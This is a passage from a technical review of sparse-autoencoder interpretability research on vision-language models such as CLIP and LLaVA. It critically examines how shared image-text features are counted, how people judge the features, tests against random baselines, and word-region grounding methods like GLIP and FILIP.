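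CLIP still manages to match pictures with captions, and Papadimitriou and colleagues explain this with pairs of features. Their bridge score for an image feature $i$ and a text feature $j$ is

$$B_{ij}=\mathbb{E}\left[z_i^{\text{image}}\,z_j^{\text{text}}\right]\,(d_i\cdot d_j)$$

The average runs over matching images and captions, and $d_i$ and $d_j$ are the two features' directions. A pair scores high if the features tend to be active together and point in similar directions. The formula follows from CLIP's use of inner products to compare image and text vectors. If both vectors are sums of features, their inner product is a sum over all pairs of features, and $B_{ij}$ is the average contribution of one pair. An image feature for surfboards can therefore help match a photograph with its caption through several text features for related descriptions.

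Two features can have a high bridge score without having related meanings. A feature that is active for nearly every image and another that is active for nearly every caption will often be active together, whatever they represent. Subtracting the score for mismatched pairs would remove this effect.

The SAE itself also seems to produce some of the separation. Papadimitriou and colleagues used each feature's direction to classify vectors as image or text, which should work well if the direction is related to modality. Many directions did classify well, especially those of the most used features, but a substantial number did little better than chance, even though only one modality activated their features. They suggest, as in the red-cube example, that images may score slightly higher on a feature than captions do, so the selection step keeps it for images and drops it for captions.

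The number of features counted as cross-modal also depends on the cut-off. Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Multi-Faceted Monosemanticity in Multimodal Representations*, also studied CLIP and classified most features as cross-modal. They scored each feature by the share of its activation that comes from the image, averaged over image-caption pairs. They called a feature image-dominated if it scored more than one standard deviation above the average for all features, text-dominated if it scored more than one below, and cross-modal otherwise.

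This rule is a poor measure of how many features are shared. In a bell-shaped distribution, about two thirds of features lie within one standard deviation of the average, wherever the average is. If half the features responded only to images and half only to text, the average and the standard deviation would both be 0.5, and every feature would count as cross-modal.

Still, the groups of features have different effects. In photographs of people, removing the image-dominated features lowered the probability of the original gender label from 0.834 to 0.785, while removing random features lowered it to 0.815. Removing the image-dominated features had no effect for text.

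### Counting shared features inside a language model

CLIP processes images and text in separate networks, but LLaVA-type models pass both through the same layers, which might lead the two to share more features. Lanza and colleagues examined the first 5,000 of the 131,072 features in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on layer 24 of LLaVA-NeXT, a later version of LLaVA. The SAE keeps 256 features active for each token.

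For each feature, the researchers found the five examples with the highest average activation over the image patches and the five with the highest average over the text tokens. They used a larger model, LLaVA-72B, to propose one label for the images and another for the texts. If both sets produced a label, they used the text encoders of CLIP and ALIGN, a similar model, to compare the two labels. They called a feature multimodal if the similarity exceeded 0.8 with both encoders. This gave 2,291 textual, 470 visual and 132 multimodal features.

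The last number depends heavily on the similarity threshold. Of 249 features that Lanza and colleagues compared, 223 (90%) passed at 0.70, 132 (53%) at 0.80 and 23 (9%) at 0.90. A similarity of 0.80 is an arbitrary cutoff for deciding that two labels mean the same thing, and CLIP can give high similarities to unrelated texts.

The two labels are also not independent. LLaVA-72B received the accompanying questions and answers when it labeled the images, and it received the images when it labeled the texts. The extra context may improve the labels, but it could also make them more alike than the activations justify.

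The count of visual features is also uncertain. An earlier method found 1,391 visual concepts among the same 5,000 features. Lanza and colleagues argue that their smaller set has better labels. In a ranking by CLIP, 45% of their labels came first for the images that had produced them, compared with 15% for the earlier method. The choice of examples affects the results somewhat. When they replaced the LLaVA-NeXT data with COCO data, the number of multimodal features among the first 1,000 fell from 19 to 9.

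Some of the shared features are convincing. One is active for pictures of breakfast plates and for words such as "eggs" and "bacon". But pictures and words can also activate the same feature for unrelated reasons. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (Liao, Yang and Wei, 2026) describes a feature in another model, Qwen2.5-VL, that responds to pictures of pugs and to the word "umpire". A count of features that both pictures and words activate would include it.

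### Changing an image feature and reading the answer

Labels describe what activates a feature, but experiments can also test what the feature does. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE on the patch vectors that CLIP's image encoder produces from ImageNet photographs. They inserted the SAE into LLaVA between the image encoder and the rest of the model. They set one feature to a fixed value at every patch, rebuilt the vectors with the SAE's decoder and passed them on to the rest of the model. They did not change the language model.

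In one test, researchers gave LLaVA a blank white image and asked for a short love poem. As they increased the activation of a feature that responds to pencils, the poem first took on attributes of pencils and then was only about pencils. In another test, the image showed a cutting board with knives and strawberries. As they lowered the knife feature's activation below zero, LLaVA first described the knives as wooden utensils and then left them out, but it still mentioned the board and the strawberries.

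In a larger test, Pach and colleagues asked LLaVA to describe the image in one word. They then measured that word's similarity, in CLIP's shared space, to the 16 images that most activate the feature they had changed. For the white image, raising each of 1,000 features in turn increased the average similarity from 0.212 to 0.259. For 1,000 ImageNet photographs and ten features, it rose from 0.211 to 0.263. By comparison, photographs score 0.185 when paired with random class names and 0.283 when paired with the right ones. Both increases are about half the difference between those two scores.

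The feature had the expected effect in these tests, but an intervention test should also check that nothing else changes. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, checked this on 100 COCO photographs, with a language model as judge. Pach and colleagues' method removed the chosen object from the description in 95 cases, but in 84 of those the new description also contained details that weren't in the photograph. When Kravets and colleagues changed only the patches covering the object, there were fewer invented details, but the removal failed in 53 cases.

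These experiments show that LLaVA connects particular image features with the right words, but not that images and text activate the same features. Pach and colleagues trained their SAE on images alone, so it can't show whether the word "pencil" activates the same feature as a picture of a pencil.

### Making images and text share features

If ordinary SAEs separate images from text, a researcher can change the SAE so that they have to share. Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini (2025), in *SPARC*, do this for three sources of vectors, which they call streams: CLIP's image encoder, CLIP's text encoder and the image-only model DINO. Each stream $s$ has its own encoder and decoder. For an image and its caption, the three encoders produce scores $h^s$ for the same list of features. SPARC adds the scores up before choosing which features to keep:

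$$I=\mathrm{TopK}\left(\sum_s h^s,\;k\right),\qquad z^s=\mathrm{ReLU}(h^s)\ \text{for features in } I,\ \text{and } 0 \text{ for all others}$$

In the red-cube example, the sums are 1.1 for "red", 1.0 for "cube", 0.5 for "short caption" and 0.3 for "plain background". With $k=2$, both the picture and the caption keep "red" and "cube", so the cube feature is now shared.

The loss adds a second kind of pressure:

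$$L=\sum_s \mathrm{err}\left(x^s,D_s(z^s)\right)+\lambda\sum_{s\neq t}\mathrm{err}\left(x^t,D_t(z^s)\right)$$

Here $D_s$ is the decoder of stream $s$, and $\mathrm{err}$ is a normalised squared error. The first sum measures the error when each stream's vectors are rebuilt from its own activations. The second is the cross-reconstruction loss, which measures the error when they are rebuilt from another stream's activations, for example when the image vector is rebuilt from the caption's activations.

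To test whether a feature means the same in two streams, Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues took the 50 test examples that activate it most in each stream and counted the labels of the objects in those images. They measured the overlap with Jaccard similarity, taking the smaller and the larger of the two streams' counts for each label and dividing the sum of the smaller counts by the sum of the larger ones. The result is 1 if the counts are identical and 0 if the streams have no labels in common. SPARC averaged 0.80, compared with 0.22 for Universal Sparse Autoencoders (USAE), an earlier method that picks one model's encoder at random in each training step and uses its output to reconstruct the vectors of all the models.

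| How the SAE selects active features | Cross-reconstruction loss | Jaccard similarity | Features active in only one or two streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jointly for all streams (SPARC) | Yes | 0.80 | 0% |
| Jointly for all streams | No | 0.73 | 0.2% |
| Separately for each stream | Yes | 0.26 | 56.4% |
| Separately for each stream | No | 0.17 | 14.3% |
| USAE | | 0.22 | 51.3% |

Nearly all of the gain comes from joint selection, so the last column is not evidence that SPARC has discovered common concepts. A feature that the joint rule never selects is inactive in all three streams, and a feature that it does select can be active in all three. The absence of partly active features follows from this design, because they can arise only when a stream's own score is never positive for a selected feature.

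The Jaccard similarity has a milder form of the same problem. Suppose the caption is only "a red thing", with a score of 0.1 for "cube". The sum for "cube" is still 0.7, which ranks second, so the image helps activate the cube feature for a caption that doesn't mention a cube. A feature's strongest text examples could come only from pairs in which the joint rule had selected it, even if the feature had no stable meaning in text. Training SPARC on shuffled image-caption pairs would show how much overlap the rule can produce on its own.

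Other measurements suggest that joint selection doesn't make individual features clearer. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues tested how well the best single feature could detect each of 432 labelled concepts, with a lower loss meaning better detection. SPARC's average loss was 0.535 for CLIP images and 0.565 for CLIP text, compared with 0.524 and 0.490 for separate selection without cross-reconstruction. Joint selection also makes each CLIP stream harder to rebuild from its own features.

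SPARC provides a common set of coordinates, which has practical uses. For example, it can highlight a named object in an image using DINO, even though DINO has no text encoder. The overlap with the object's true outline was 0.143, close to the 0.157 of a similar method that uses CLIP's own image-text similarity. An SAE with separate selection reached 0.129, so the joint rule accounts for only part of the result.

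Liao and colleagues take a less direct approach with S2AE. They argue that features in Qwen2.5-VL often have unclear meanings because the patches that activate them are scattered over unrelated parts of the image. A feature for a park bench, for instance, may also respond to the grass. S2AE first groups patches into regions, using how strongly the patches attend to each other and how close together they are. Training then adds two penalties:

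$$L_{\text{exclusive}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j}\left(\sum_{g}s_j^g\right)^2,\qquad L_{\text{group}}=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{g}\sum_{j}s_j^g$$

There are $N$ features and $G$ regions, and $s_j^g$ is the square root of the number of patches in region $g$ where feature $j$ is active. If a feature is active on four patches, all in one region, the term in brackets is 2 and its square is 4. If the four patches are split evenly between two regions, the square is 8. The exclusive penalty therefore pushes each feature towards a single region.

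The group penalty pushes the patches within a region to use the same features. One feature that covers four patches of a region adds 2 to the sum, while four features that each cover one patch add 4.

With these penalties, the average overlap between a feature's patches and its best-matching region rose from 0.516 to 0.594 at layer 15. The SAE also used fewer active features, roughly 180 to 215 per token instead of 256, and still explained over 99% of the variance in the model's vectors. But Liao and colleagues formed the test regions the same way as the training regions, so the higher overlap mainly shows that the penalties worked and doesn't show that the regions match real objects.

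Both penalties apply only to image patches, so any effect on text would be more interesting than an effect on images. Liao and colleagues had language models summarise what activates each feature in images and what activates it in text, then judge whether the summaries agree. Each cell in the table gives the number for an ordinary SAE first, then the number for S2AE. The last column is the product of the two before it.

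| Layer | Features with both an image and a text summary | Summaries agree, among those features | Summaries agree, among all summarised features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77.2% → 72.1% | 29.4% → 33.7% | 22.7% → 24.3% |
| 10 | 77.0% → 48.2% | 32.7% → 36.6% | 25.2% → 17.6% |
| 15 | 68.1% → 40.4% | 32.2% → 34.8% | 21.9% → 14.1% |
| 20 | 65.6% → 54.9% | 30.8% → 31.9% | 20.2% → 17.5% |

Liao and colleagues emphasise the rise in agreement, which occurs at every layer. But far fewer features have both kinds of summary, so the share of features with one consistent meaning across images and text falls at three of the four layers. The rise may partly come from losing features whose summaries disagreed. Losing features may also partly explain their finding that the texts activating each multimodal feature become more similar to one another.

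In *SAVERA*, Shen, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe VL-SAE as an earlier method that also studies concepts in a sparse space shared by images and text. They point out that a feature in such a space may still mean different things for images and text. SAVERA therefore adds a loss that compares each feature's activations on many images with its activations on their captions. The loss pushes the correlation between the two towards 1, and the correlations between different features towards 0.

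SAVERA's captions mentioned absent objects less often than captions from seven other methods of connecting the same image encoder and language model. But SAVERA also has a separate module that restores the original image information, so this comparison can't show what the shared features contributed.

### Are the shared features discovered or imposed?

How well an SAE rebuilds the model's vectors can't settle whether images and text really share features, because different dictionaries can rebuild the same vectors about equally well. Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, therefore tested their method on artificial data for which they knew the right answer. Their starting assumption is that a truly shared feature $k$ has the same average squared activation for images and for text:

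$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{images}}[z_k^2]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{text}}[z_k^2]$$

One method adds a small term to the SAE's loss that favors similar activations for an image and its caption. Unlike SPARC's joint rule, this term only encourages shared features, so the SAE can still use different features for the image and the caption.

Dhimoïla and colleagues scored each SAE on how closely its activations matched the true ones (higher is better). In an artificial dataset where each shared concept had the same direction in both modalities, the ordinary SAE scored 0.29 and the SAE with the extra term scored 0.52. In another dataset, where each shared concept had a different direction in each modality, both SAEs scored about 0.82. So the extra term helped the SAE find shared directions that existed, without producing false ones.

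An ordinary SAE can miss shared features, so the one-sided modality scores that Papadimitriou and colleagues found may partly reflect their method. This weakens the case that CLIP's features are mostly separate. Dhimoïla and colleagues, who share a coauthor (Fel) with the Papadimitriou paper, reached nearly the opposite conclusion when they applied their SAE to six real models, including CLIP and SigLIP. Features that respond to both modalities carried all of the information that matches images with captions, while features that respond to only one explained the modality gap. Removing the single-modality features closed the gap without harming performance.

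The removal result is the best evidence so far that an encoder trained in the ordinary way has shared features, because removing features tests what they contribute, but it is not conclusive. The extra term is stricter than the starting assumption, since it rewards activity on the same image-caption pair, and two features can have equal average activation without ever being active on the same pair. Even with this term, the SAE only partly recovered the artificial shared features. Real models may also be organised in ways that neither artificial dataset represents.

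Kravets and colleagues provide direct evidence that training can make images and text share features in language models that take image tokens. Their method, VISTA, starts from a language model that already has an SAE trained on text, with labelled features. They freeze the language model and the image encoder and train only the projector, which turns image patches into tokens. They train it on the usual loss plus the SAE's error in reconstructing the image tokens, so the projector learns to produce tokens that text features can describe.

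Success meant that a language model judged at least one label from the three most active features at each layer to fit the image. With DINOv2 as the image encoder and Gemma-2-2B as the language model, the extra loss roughly tripled the share of matches. Without it, text features fitted image tokens only in the late layers of Gemma and did not fit them well in any layer of LLaMA-3.1-8B.

Krojer and colleagues found that image tokens entering a language model most resemble words from its middle layers. An SAE trained on text from an early layer may therefore be the wrong dictionary for them. That would reconcile the previous result with Wybitul and colleagues' finding that images and words match from layer one.

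Interventions confirm that the new features affect what the model writes. Kravets and colleagues added or subtracted the directions of text features at the image patches covering an object. They scored each edit 0 if it failed, 1 if it worked but added invented details to the description, and 2 if it worked without adding any. VISTA with DINOv2 averaged 1.43 for removing objects and 1.46 for replacing them. The best methods based on image features averaged 1.06 and 0.99.

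The same edits averaged only 0.22 and 0.06 on a model trained without the extra loss, so the extra training created most of the effect. VISTA's features are shared in the sense that a direction learned from text changes what the model writes about an image, but they are a poor guide to how an ordinary vision-language model represents images.

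## Do people understand these features, and do they beat random ones?

In most of the experiments on sparse features so far, a language model or the researchers decided whether a feature had a clear meaning. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) instead analysed answers from 377 participants, who had to point to a feature in a new image or describe it in their own words.

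Earlier studies mostly used a multiple-choice task. Participants saw images that strongly activate a feature and images that barely activate it, then picked which of two new images belonged with the first group. Colin and colleagues found that people can choose correctly without understanding the feature. They replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the feature. Participants were still right in 60.0% of trials for one model and 53.6% for another, compared with 50% for guessing. This was probably because they could still rule out the wrong image. Correcting for this advantage reversed the order of the two models.

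### Pointing at a feature and describing it

The new study covers six vision transformers. ViT-S and the larger ViT-B learned to classify images from labels. The other four are the same size as ViT-B and comprise DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learned from images alone, and the image encoders of CLIP and SigLIP. For each model, the researchers trained a TopK SAE on patch vectors from the last layer, using about 1.28 million ImageNet photographs. They then chose the three features that mattered most for classifying each of 559 photographs from different broad categories, which gave between 545 and 1,305 different features per model.

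Participants saw an artificial image that strongly activates the feature, the nine photographs that activate it most, and heatmaps showing where in those photographs it is active. In the pointing task, they clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected to find the feature. Let $p$ be the share of pixels with a lower heatmap value than the one they clicked, and $p_\mu$ the share with a value below the heatmap's average. The score is

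$$s=\begin{cases}0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p<p_\mu\\[2ex] 0.5+0.5\,\dfrac{p-p_\mu}{1-p_\mu} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The scale gives somewhat lower scores to features whose activity is concentrated in a small area. If 80% of the pixels lie below the average for such a feature, a click on a pixel hotter than 90% of the others scores 0.75. If the activity is spread out and only 50% of the pixels lie below the average, the same click scores 0.90. Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as chance, but random clicks would average $0.75-0.5\,p_\mu$, where $p_\mu$ is the fraction of pixels below the average. That is 0.35 for the concentrated feature and 0.50 for the spread-out one.

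In the description task, participants wrote a short description of a feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers measured plausibility as the CLIP similarity between the description and the nine photographs, cropped to where the feature is most active. Descriptions paired with the wrong feature have an average plausibility of 0.19. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature, measured with a sentence-embedding model.

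| Model | Learned from | Pointing (0–100) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Images and captions | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Images and captions | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

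People understood something about the features of every model, since all the pointing scores were well above 50 and all the plausibility scores were above 0.19. But CLIP and SigLIP scored below ViT-B on all three measures. In the pointing task, CLIP scored 6 points lower than ViT-B, and SigLIP almost 15 points lower.

Participants' confidence correlated only weakly with plausibility (0.34) and agreement (0.30). They were most confident about DINOv2, which came last for pointing and agreement. This is a problem for the many studies in Kibria and colleagues' review that relied on qualitative judgement, because researchers can presumably also be confident and wrong about a feature.

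### What makes a feature easier to understand

Colin and colleagues found two properties that go with higher scores. One is locality, the degree to which a feature's activity concentrates on a few pixels. To measure it, they add up a heatmap's pixel values and divide the total by the square root of the sum of the squared values. If $r$ is the result and $n$ is the number of pixels, the locality is

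$$H=\frac{\sqrt{n}-r}{\sqrt{n}-1}$$

With four pixels, the heatmap (1, 0, 0, 0) has a locality score of 1, (1, 1, 0, 0) scores 0.59 and (1, 1, 1, 1) scores 0. Across the six models, average locality had a rank correlation of 0.91 with pointing, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. This makes sense, because a feature that is active only on a bird's beak gives people something definite to point at and name, while one that covers half the scene doesn't. The scoring rule probably doesn't explain the pointing result, because it gives random clicks lower scores on concentrated features.

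The other property is agreement with human judgments about broad categories, such as that a buffalo is more like a spider than like grass. Models that agreed more with people on the THINGS dataset had more interpretable features, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.85. On a second dataset the correlations were 0.60 to 0.71 and not statistically significant. Agreement on fine distinctions, such as those between butterfly species, showed no clear relation to interpretability.

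Six models are very few for a correlation analysis, and Colin and colleagues report more than 30 correlations, so a few could look significant by chance. Models with local features may also differ from the others in ways nobody measured. Still, the locality result is strong enough to take seriously, and DINOv3 offers some support for it. Its training explicitly encourages local features, and it scored almost 9 points above DINOv2 in the pointing task.

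The small sample also weakens their conclusion that interpretability is unrelated to capability. Interpretability correlated negatively with ImageNet accuracy (−0.48 to −0.60) and with accuracy at labelling image regions (−0.54 to −0.77). None of these correlations was significant, but six models are too few to rule out a trade-off.

### Did the comparison favour the supervised models?

The study used ImageNet to train the SAEs, to choose features by their importance for its categories, and to supply the images participants saw. This probably favours models trained to sort photographs into labelled categories. CLIP may have clear features for printed text or social situations that participants never saw because those features hardly matter for ImageNet. In the pointing task, people could also do well by clicking on the main object without understanding the feature, and this would work best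 for models whose features activate on the labelled object.

The size of CLIP's disadvantage also depends on how the heatmaps are made. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks with a different heatmap method, ViT-B's lead over CLIP shrank from 6.3 points to 1.6, while its lead over SigLIP was 16 points. ViT-S fell below both CLIP and DINOv3. The evidence that features are harder to locate is therefore fairly robust for SigLIP but not for CLIP. The plausibility ranking was more consistent. ViT-B ranked above CLIP and SigLIP under all seven image-text models that the researchers used as judges.

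The results also depend on which SAE is used. Colin and colleagues trained a second SAE for each model, starting from different random weights, and only about half of CLIP's features had a close match in the second SAE. Counting only the matched features lowered CLIP's pointing score from 79.7 to 76.4 and raised SigLIP's from 71.4 to 74.3.

All the features came from the last layer, but LLaVA takes CLIP's patch vectors from an earlier one, so the ranking may not hold for the features a language model receives.

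### What captions add

The supervised models differ from CLIP in both training data and training goal, so the study can't show how learning from captions affects a model's features. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) examined this effect in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* by comparing CLIP with DINOv2. They trained SAEs with 24,576 features and inspected the images that activate the features.

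One CLIP feature responds to car accidents, crashed planes and cartoon crashes. Another responds to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana Beach, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. Stevens and colleagues looked for the closest DINOv2 features and found one that was active for the Brazilian images, but the ImageNet photographs that activated it most showed lamps. They conclude that language supervision produces abstract concepts that hold across visual styles.

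These examples are hand-picked, and the search ran only from CLIP to DINOv2. Starting from DINOv2 might have revealed clear features that CLIP lacks. The findings are still compatible with those of Colin and colleagues. A feature for accidents may be easy to name from examples but hard to locate in a picture, and a model can have some striking abstract features even if its typical feature is hard to understand.

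CLIP and DINO models also differ greatly in how much data they were trained on. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, removed this difference by training both from scratch with the same architecture, on the same 10 million images, for 20 passes each. Only CLIP received the captions. A simple classifier on top of each encoder reached almost the same ImageNet accuracy, 65.8% with CLIP and 66.4% with DINO.

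The researchers then looked for pairs of images that were similar in one model but not the other. Pairs similar only in CLIP tended to share a type of object or printed text, while those similar only in DINO tended to share colours or a visual style. CLIP was also better at telling apart car models (74.7% against 54.1%) and bird species (52.3% against 43.0%), though slightly worse on flowers. When Liu and colleagues built each encoder into LLaVA, CLIP scored higher at reading text in images (47.5% against 40.0%), and the two were nearly equal on most other tasks.

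So captions lead a model to group images more by what they show, even with the data held constant. This supports part of Stevens and colleagues' explanation, but the study compared whole-image vectors and did not examine SAE features or test them on people. Better grouping by object type also doesn't seem to be enough to make features understandable, because SigLIP learned from captions too, and participants did about as badly with its features as with DINOv2's.

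### Dictionaries that are partly random

A feature can look meaningful even if training did little to find it. Among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance, and people and language models are good at finding a common theme in a few examples. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore tested SAEs in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*.

The first test used artificial data whose true features were known. Each data vector was the sum of about 20 directions from a set of 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and some directions appeared far more often than others. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. Yet three of them, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them frequent ones. TopK recovered 43%. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered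 99.9%, while BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200.

Colin and colleagues used TopK, so the lowest figures don't apply to their features. Those figures are more relevant to the BatchTopK SAEs of Papadimitriou and colleagues, who found that only heavily used features reliably reappear in a second training run. The percentages are specific to this simulation. Nobody knows how many true features a real image encoder has, or whether its vectors are sums of separate features.

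For the second test, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, and compared them with versions in which one part stayed random. In one version, the features' directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, the directions could change but had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. In the third, the encoder weights were frozen, so training could not change what each feature responds to. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs on one layer of Gemma. The concept test uses a single feature to predict, for example, the sentiment of a text, and guessing scores 0.50. The editing test changes one fact about a thing, such as the country a city is in, and checks whether other facts stay the same.

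| Version | Variance explained | Concept test | Editing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Directions close to random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues also had one language model describe each feature and another use the description to predict which texts activate it. The average accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the one with directions close to random.

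They conclude that the partly random versions match trained SAEs, but no single version matches them on every test, so the conclusion holds only if we pick the best version for each one. With a random encoder, only about 30% of features had descriptions that predicted their activity with an accuracy above 0.7. The version that comes closest is also less random than it sounds, because training can still turn its directions a good way towards real concepts. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting value can reach a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any other direction, since $0.8^2+0.6^2=1$.

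The results cast more doubt on the tests than on the SAEs. A dictionary with random directions scores 0.69 on the concept test, so a score of 0.72 is little evidence that training found the right features. Averages can also hide problems. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports that the features contributing most to the activity of language-model SAEs are less interpretable and more redundant than the rest.

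It is unclear how far this carries over to vision. Korznikov and colleagues checked CLIP only by eye, comparing images that activate trained features with images that activate features of an SAE with random weights. The trained features looked clearer in some layers, but many in other layers were ambiguous. Colin and colleagues compared image models with each other, not trained SAEs with partly random ones, so their study doesn't answer the question either. The missing experiment would show participants features from both kinds of SAE without telling them which is which.

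### Scoring features without asking people

Experiments on people are slow, so many researchers use an automatic measure, the monosemanticity score. Pach and colleagues introduced it in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. A feature scores high if the images that activate it resemble each other:

$$\text{MS}_k=\frac{\sum_{n\neq m}\tilde a_n\tilde a_m\,s_{nm}}{\sum_{n\neq m}\tilde a_n\tilde a_m}$$

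Here $\tilde a_n$ is the activation of feature $k$ on image $n$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $s_{nm}$ is the similarity of images $n$ and $m$ according to a separate image encoder. Pach and colleagues used DINOv2 for this. (Their printed formula divides by the number of pairs instead, but they describe a weighted average, and only that fits the high scores they report.)

Suppose a feature has an activation of 1 on two pictures of parrots, 0.2 on a picture of a ruler and 0 on everything else. If the parrot pictures have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.1 to the ruler picture, the score is (0.9 + 0.02 + 0.02)/1.4, or 0.67. If the activation on the ruler picture were also 1, the score would drop to 0.37.

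To compare the score with human judgement, Pach and colleagues showed 71 people pairs of image sets and asked which set was more focused on a single thing. The majority agreed with the score on 79.0% of the 1,000 questions. Agreement was 55.7%, barely better than guessing, when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, and 93.5% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9. The score therefore captures large differences in how alike a set of images looks. But this test is easier than the ones Colin and colleagues set, because participants never had to say what a feature meant or predict where it would be active.

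Pach and colleagues also report that the best of CLIP's original neurons scored only 0.01, while the best features in their SAEs scored between 0.57 and 1.00. The figures for the largest SAEs are less impressive than they look, because a bigger dictionary has more chances to contain one feature with an extreme score. A feature active on just two nearly identical photographs would score close to 1.

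The score also depends on which encoder is used to measure similarity, so we can't compare scores from studies that used different encoders. In some encoders, even unrelated images have similar vectors. In *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, Filus and Pokuciński (2026) measured an average similarity between images of 0.52 in CLIP, 0.33 in BLIP2 and 0.07 in DINOv3. A feature that responded to images at random would therefore score about 0.52 with CLIP and 0.07 with DINOv3. Real SAE features also scored highest with CLIP and lowest with DINOv3.

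Filus and Pokuciński propose a score that needs no outside encoder. They take the images that activate a feature, list the other SAE features active on each image, and measure how much these lists overlap. For SAEs trained on DINOv3, the new score mostly agrees with the old one, with correlations between 0.50 and 0.93. For SAEs trained on CLIP, the correlations range from 0.22 to 0.90. The new score was better at predicting which CLIP-based SAEs would lose the most accuracy on a class when one to eight of the features most relevant to that class were removed. But because the score is calculated only from features in the same dictionary, it provides no independent check on whether that dictionary makes sense to people.

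### Checking features against labelled concepts

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) compared features with concepts that people had marked in images. They used COCO's object labels and CUB, a collection of bird photographs labelled for traits such as breast pattern and wing colour. For each concept, they searched for up to three features that together are active on the images with that label and inactive on the others.

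A feature could pass this test because it responds to something that usually accompanies the concept, such as a background. So Klotz and colleagues also used an image-editing model to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect, for example a bird whose plain breast becomes spotted. This edit should switch on the features matched to "spotted" and switch off those matched to "plain". Their score adds the two effects. If "spotted" switched on in 60% of the pairs and "plain" switched off in 50%, with no changes in the wrong direction, the score would be 1.1.

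They then ran each measure on trained SAEs, on an SAE with untrained weights and on random activations. The average monosemanticity score was nearly the same for all three, though Pach and colleagues designed it for single features, so averaging it over a whole SAE is not quite its intended use. The match with labelled concepts dropped clearly for the untrained and random versions, and the score on edited pairs fell almost to zero.

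This is the best evidence so far that SAEs trained on image encoders find more than random features would. But an untrained SAE is a weaker baseline than the one Korznikov and colleagues used, in which everything except the directions was trained. The trained SAEs also matched the concepts much less well than ordinary classifiers that Klotz and colleagues trained on the same image vectors, so the vectors contain information about these concepts that small groups of features don't capture.

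Larger dictionaries did not reliably help. For TopK SAEs on the bird photographs, the match with labelled concepts improved up to 2,048 features, but the response to edited images peaked much earlier and then fell sharply. These dictionaries had at most 4,096 features, compared with 7,680 for most of the models in Colin and colleagues' study and 24,576 in Stevens and colleagues'. Those larger SAEs were also trained on far more images, so they may not show the same decline. Neither study tested its features on images that differ in a single concept.

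## Does linking words to image regions show what the model relied on?

Models that learn explicit alignment can draw a labelled box around an object. Such a box is easier to understand than a sparse feature, because anyone can check whether one labelled "red cube" contains a red cube. But a correct box shows only that the model can locate the cube, and the model may have used something else to answer a question about it.

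### Training a model to match words with regions

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Grounded Language-Image Pre-training*, trained a model called GLIP on labelled matches between phrases and regions. An image encoder produces a vector for each candidate region, and a language encoder produces one for each word. If the region vectors are the rows of a matrix $O$ and the word vectors are the rows of $P$, the matching scores are

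$$S=OP^{\top}$$

Each entry of $S$ compares one region with one word. The loss raises the entry if the labels link the two and lowers it if they don't. People annotated 3 million of the 27 million training examples. The other 24 million were captioned web images with boxes generated by an earlier model.

FILIP, which Yao, Huang and colleagues (2021) introduced in *FILIP*, needs no boxes. It keeps CLIP's contrastive loss but computes the similarity of an image and a caption from patches and words:

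$$s=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\max_r\;x_r\cdot y_k$$

Here $y_k$ is the vector of word $k$, $x_r$ is the vector of patch $r$, and $n$ is the number of words. For each word, the formula takes the best-matching patch, then averages over the words. Here is an invented example with three words and three regions:

| | Cube region | Sphere region | Floor | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cube" | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
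| "left" | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| "sphere" | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The caption's score for this image is 0.6, the average of the last column. FILIP also computes a score in the other direction, taking each region's similarity to its best-matching word. Those values are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1, which average 0.53. Training raises both scores for matching image-caption pairs relative to mismatched ones.

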